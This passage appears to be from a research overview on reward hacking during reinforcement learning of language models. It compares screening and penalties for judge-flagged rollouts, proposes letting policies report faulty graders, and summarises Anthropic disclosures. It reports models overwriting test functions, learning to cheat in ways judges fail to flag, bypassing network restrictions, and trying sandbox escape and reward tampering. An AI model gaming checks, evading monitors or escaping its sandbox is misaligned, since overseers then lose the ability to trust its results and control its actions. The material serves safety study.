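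Until the verifier is fixed, the pipeline can drop the rollouts that a judge flags (called screening) or lower their reward. The table shows the effect in a GRPO group of eight rollouts with two honest successes, two flagged successes and four failures.

| Treatment of flagged rollouts | Advantage of honest successes | Advantage of flagged successes | Advantage of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the reward of 1 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
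| Drop them from the group | +1.41 | None | −0.71 |
| Change the reward to 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Change the reward to −1 | +1.41 | −1.41 | 0 |

Screening removes the two flagged rollouts from the update, while a reward of −1 discourages them. In both cases, the judge's verdict also affects the other rollouts in the group, even when it is a false alarm.

### How screening and penalties compare

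A simple calculation suggests that penalties should suppress cheating more strongly. Suppose a successful cheat earns 1, the judge catches a share d of them, and each one it catches earns −λ. The average reward for cheating is

(1 − d) − λd

If the judge catches 90% of cheating responses and λ is 1, the average reward for cheating is −0.8, so training discourages it. With screening, the caught responses have no effect, but the other 10% still get full reward, so training keeps favouring cheating, though more slowly.

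*Steering RL Training* compared the two on medium and hard LeetCode problems. A loophole let the policy, Qwen3-4B, replace the function that ran the tests. Training lasted 200 steps, with 16 rollouts per problem and three seeds for each setting. Without any intervention, the policy found the loophole after about 80 to 100 steps and eventually cheated on roughly 79% of the evaluation problems.

With a perfect detector, cheating stayed near 0% under penalties but rose to 0.9% under screening. Screening may have been slightly weaker because it removed successful cheats but kept correct solutions that also tried to replace the tests. When detector accuracy varied, cheating exceeded 20% in four screening runs but only one penalty run.

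The judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, called once per rollout without reasoning. Its accuracy at identifying reward hacks was 67% before training and about 50% during it. It still caught roughly 85–95% of the cheating, because most of its errors were false alarms. Penalizing the rollouts it flagged gave some protection, but screening them out failed to prevent cheating in two of three runs. Both methods left the policy significantly worse at coding with this judge than with a perfect detector or a probe, which is a simple classifier applied to the policy's internal activity. At equal detector accuracy, screening lowered coding performance by 2.3 points less than penalties did, because losing a good rollout is less harmful than teaching the policy to avoid what it did in that rollout.

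A larger follow-up gives less reason to trust penalties. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained the same model for 400 steps with ten seeds per setting. When they simply penalised what a judge flagged, the model still learned to cheat in most runs. Screening with a judge did no better. Weak penalties failed to stop cheating, while the heaviest left 40% of runs with almost no correct answers.

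A penalty can fail because it makes the judge part of the reward. The policy can raise its average reward by cheating less or by cheating in ways the judge doesn't flag, and the algorithm reinforces whichever works. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds 35% of the time and λ is 1. By the formula above, cheating has a higher average reward than honest attempts if the judge catches fewer than 32.5% of cheats, ignoring false alarms. Screening also creates some pressure to avoid being flagged.

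The judge's accuracy before training is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will work as a penalty. Wong and colleagues tested four judges with similar accuracy on a fixed set, but the more capable ones were generally more robust during training. With GLM 5.1 as the judge, the policy solved 19.4% of problems without the loophole, compared with 12.7% with Qwen3 235B. Simulated judges with 70% or 90% accuracy worked at least as well as the real ones because their errors were random, so the policy had no pattern to learn.

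In three of the runs, the accuracy of the judge used for the penalty fell by 43%. On the same rollouts, the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. Keeping the judge that tracks disagreement out of the reward is sensible, but does not make it fully independent of the judge used in the reward, so people still need to read a random sample.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) found that penalties kept cheating below 20% and preserved performance on the real task, and that larger penalties worked better. Its interventions used the true reward or knowledge of which rollouts had cheated, so there was no judge for the policy to exploit. This difference can explain much of the conflict with results from judge-based penalties. Penalties are a reasonable choice when a program can detect cheating reliably, but they are a poor substitute for fixing the verifier when detection depends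 on a model's judgment.

Cheating also depends on how hard the tasks are. When Wong and colleagues trained without a judge, they found cheating in every run on their hard problems and in 60% of runs on an easier set. Honest attempts at the easier problems earned reward more often, which gave the policy something to learn other than cheating.

### Letting the policy report faulty graders

The policy is sometimes the first to encounter a fault. Dearnaley's *Reporting Tasks as Reward-Hackable* proposes letting the policy report the task instead of exploiting it. An accepted report would receive a slightly higher reward than a success, for example 1.1 instead of 1.

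The policy could earn the bonus with false reports. If it solves a task 5% of the time, a false report earns more reward on average than an attempt once the judges accept more than 4.5% of such reports. If each rejected report loses 1 point, the judges would have to accept more than half for false reports to earn more. False reports would therefore have the largest advantage over attempts on the hardest tasks, where the judges are also most likely to be unsure.

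Dearnaley suggests requiring a policy that reports a faulty grader to prove it by explaining the fault and submitting two nearly identical wrong solutions, only one of which passes. Several judges would examine the report, and a person would confirm it. Some tasks would have graders known to be sound, to catch false reports, and others would have graders with a known fault, to catch policies that exploit it without reporting it. If the policy occasionally made a mistaken report, it would only have to attempt the task again without the option to report a fault.

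The replies to a later version, *RLVR that rewards red teaming the training environment*, are mostly about how to check the reports. Training produces many rollouts in parallel, so a human reviewer could receive many reports before the policy learned to stop sending bad ones. A judge could keep up, but the policy would then be training against that judge. One reply suggests giving the reported instructions to a weaker model and accepting the report only if the instructions raise that model's reward on other tasks. This would work for a general loophole, but less well for a vague rubric or a fault in a single answer key.

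That reply also suggests asking for reports only after the attempt is over and applying the bonus only to the words of the report, so that the policy would not give up its task reward by being honest. The attempt should not be penalised because of the report, since that would encourage the policy to hide what it had done. The pipeline could drop the attempt instead, though a policy that expects this has little incentive to do the task well.

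Another commenter questions whether promising a larger reward for reports would have any effect, since training reinforces what the policy does and doesn't make it want reward. On this view, the bonus can only reinforce honest reports that the policy already makes. Both proposals are untested and mainly concern graders that are too lenient. Training a policy to search for loopholes may also make it better at exploiting them.

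### What Anthropic discloses about reviewing rollouts

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, describe reviews of training as well as tests of the finished model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a section on reviewing training data, which covers signs that the model was thinking about its grader, problems in computer-use environments, and reward hacking and lying during reinforcement learning. The card for Mythos Preview describes large-scale monitoring of the model's internal activity on training transcripts.

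According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic used summarising tools to review several hundred thousand training transcripts. In about 0.05% of episodes, the model tried to bypass network restrictions to get data that would shortcut its task, and it succeeded in about 0.01% of all episodes. At that success rate, a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would include no successful case 90% of the time. A sample large enough to track common verifier errors would probably miss a serious error that rare, so it is useful to also run a low-compute scan on every rollout.

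Anthropic also describes automated reviews of all its training environments before and during runs. By spring 2026, it was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only once they were repaired. In some cases, human reviewers had wrongly dismissed automated flags as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer. Anthropic doesn't say how often this happened or how many faults the automated review missed. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

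Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable, to see what such faults can do. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its sandbox, attack other systems and tamper with its own reward. It misbehaved more than the same model before this training and more than several public Claude models. The faults had arisen in ordinary work, unlike those in experiments with planted loopholes. But every environment was exploitable, so the result doesn't show how much harm a few of them would do in a normal training mix.
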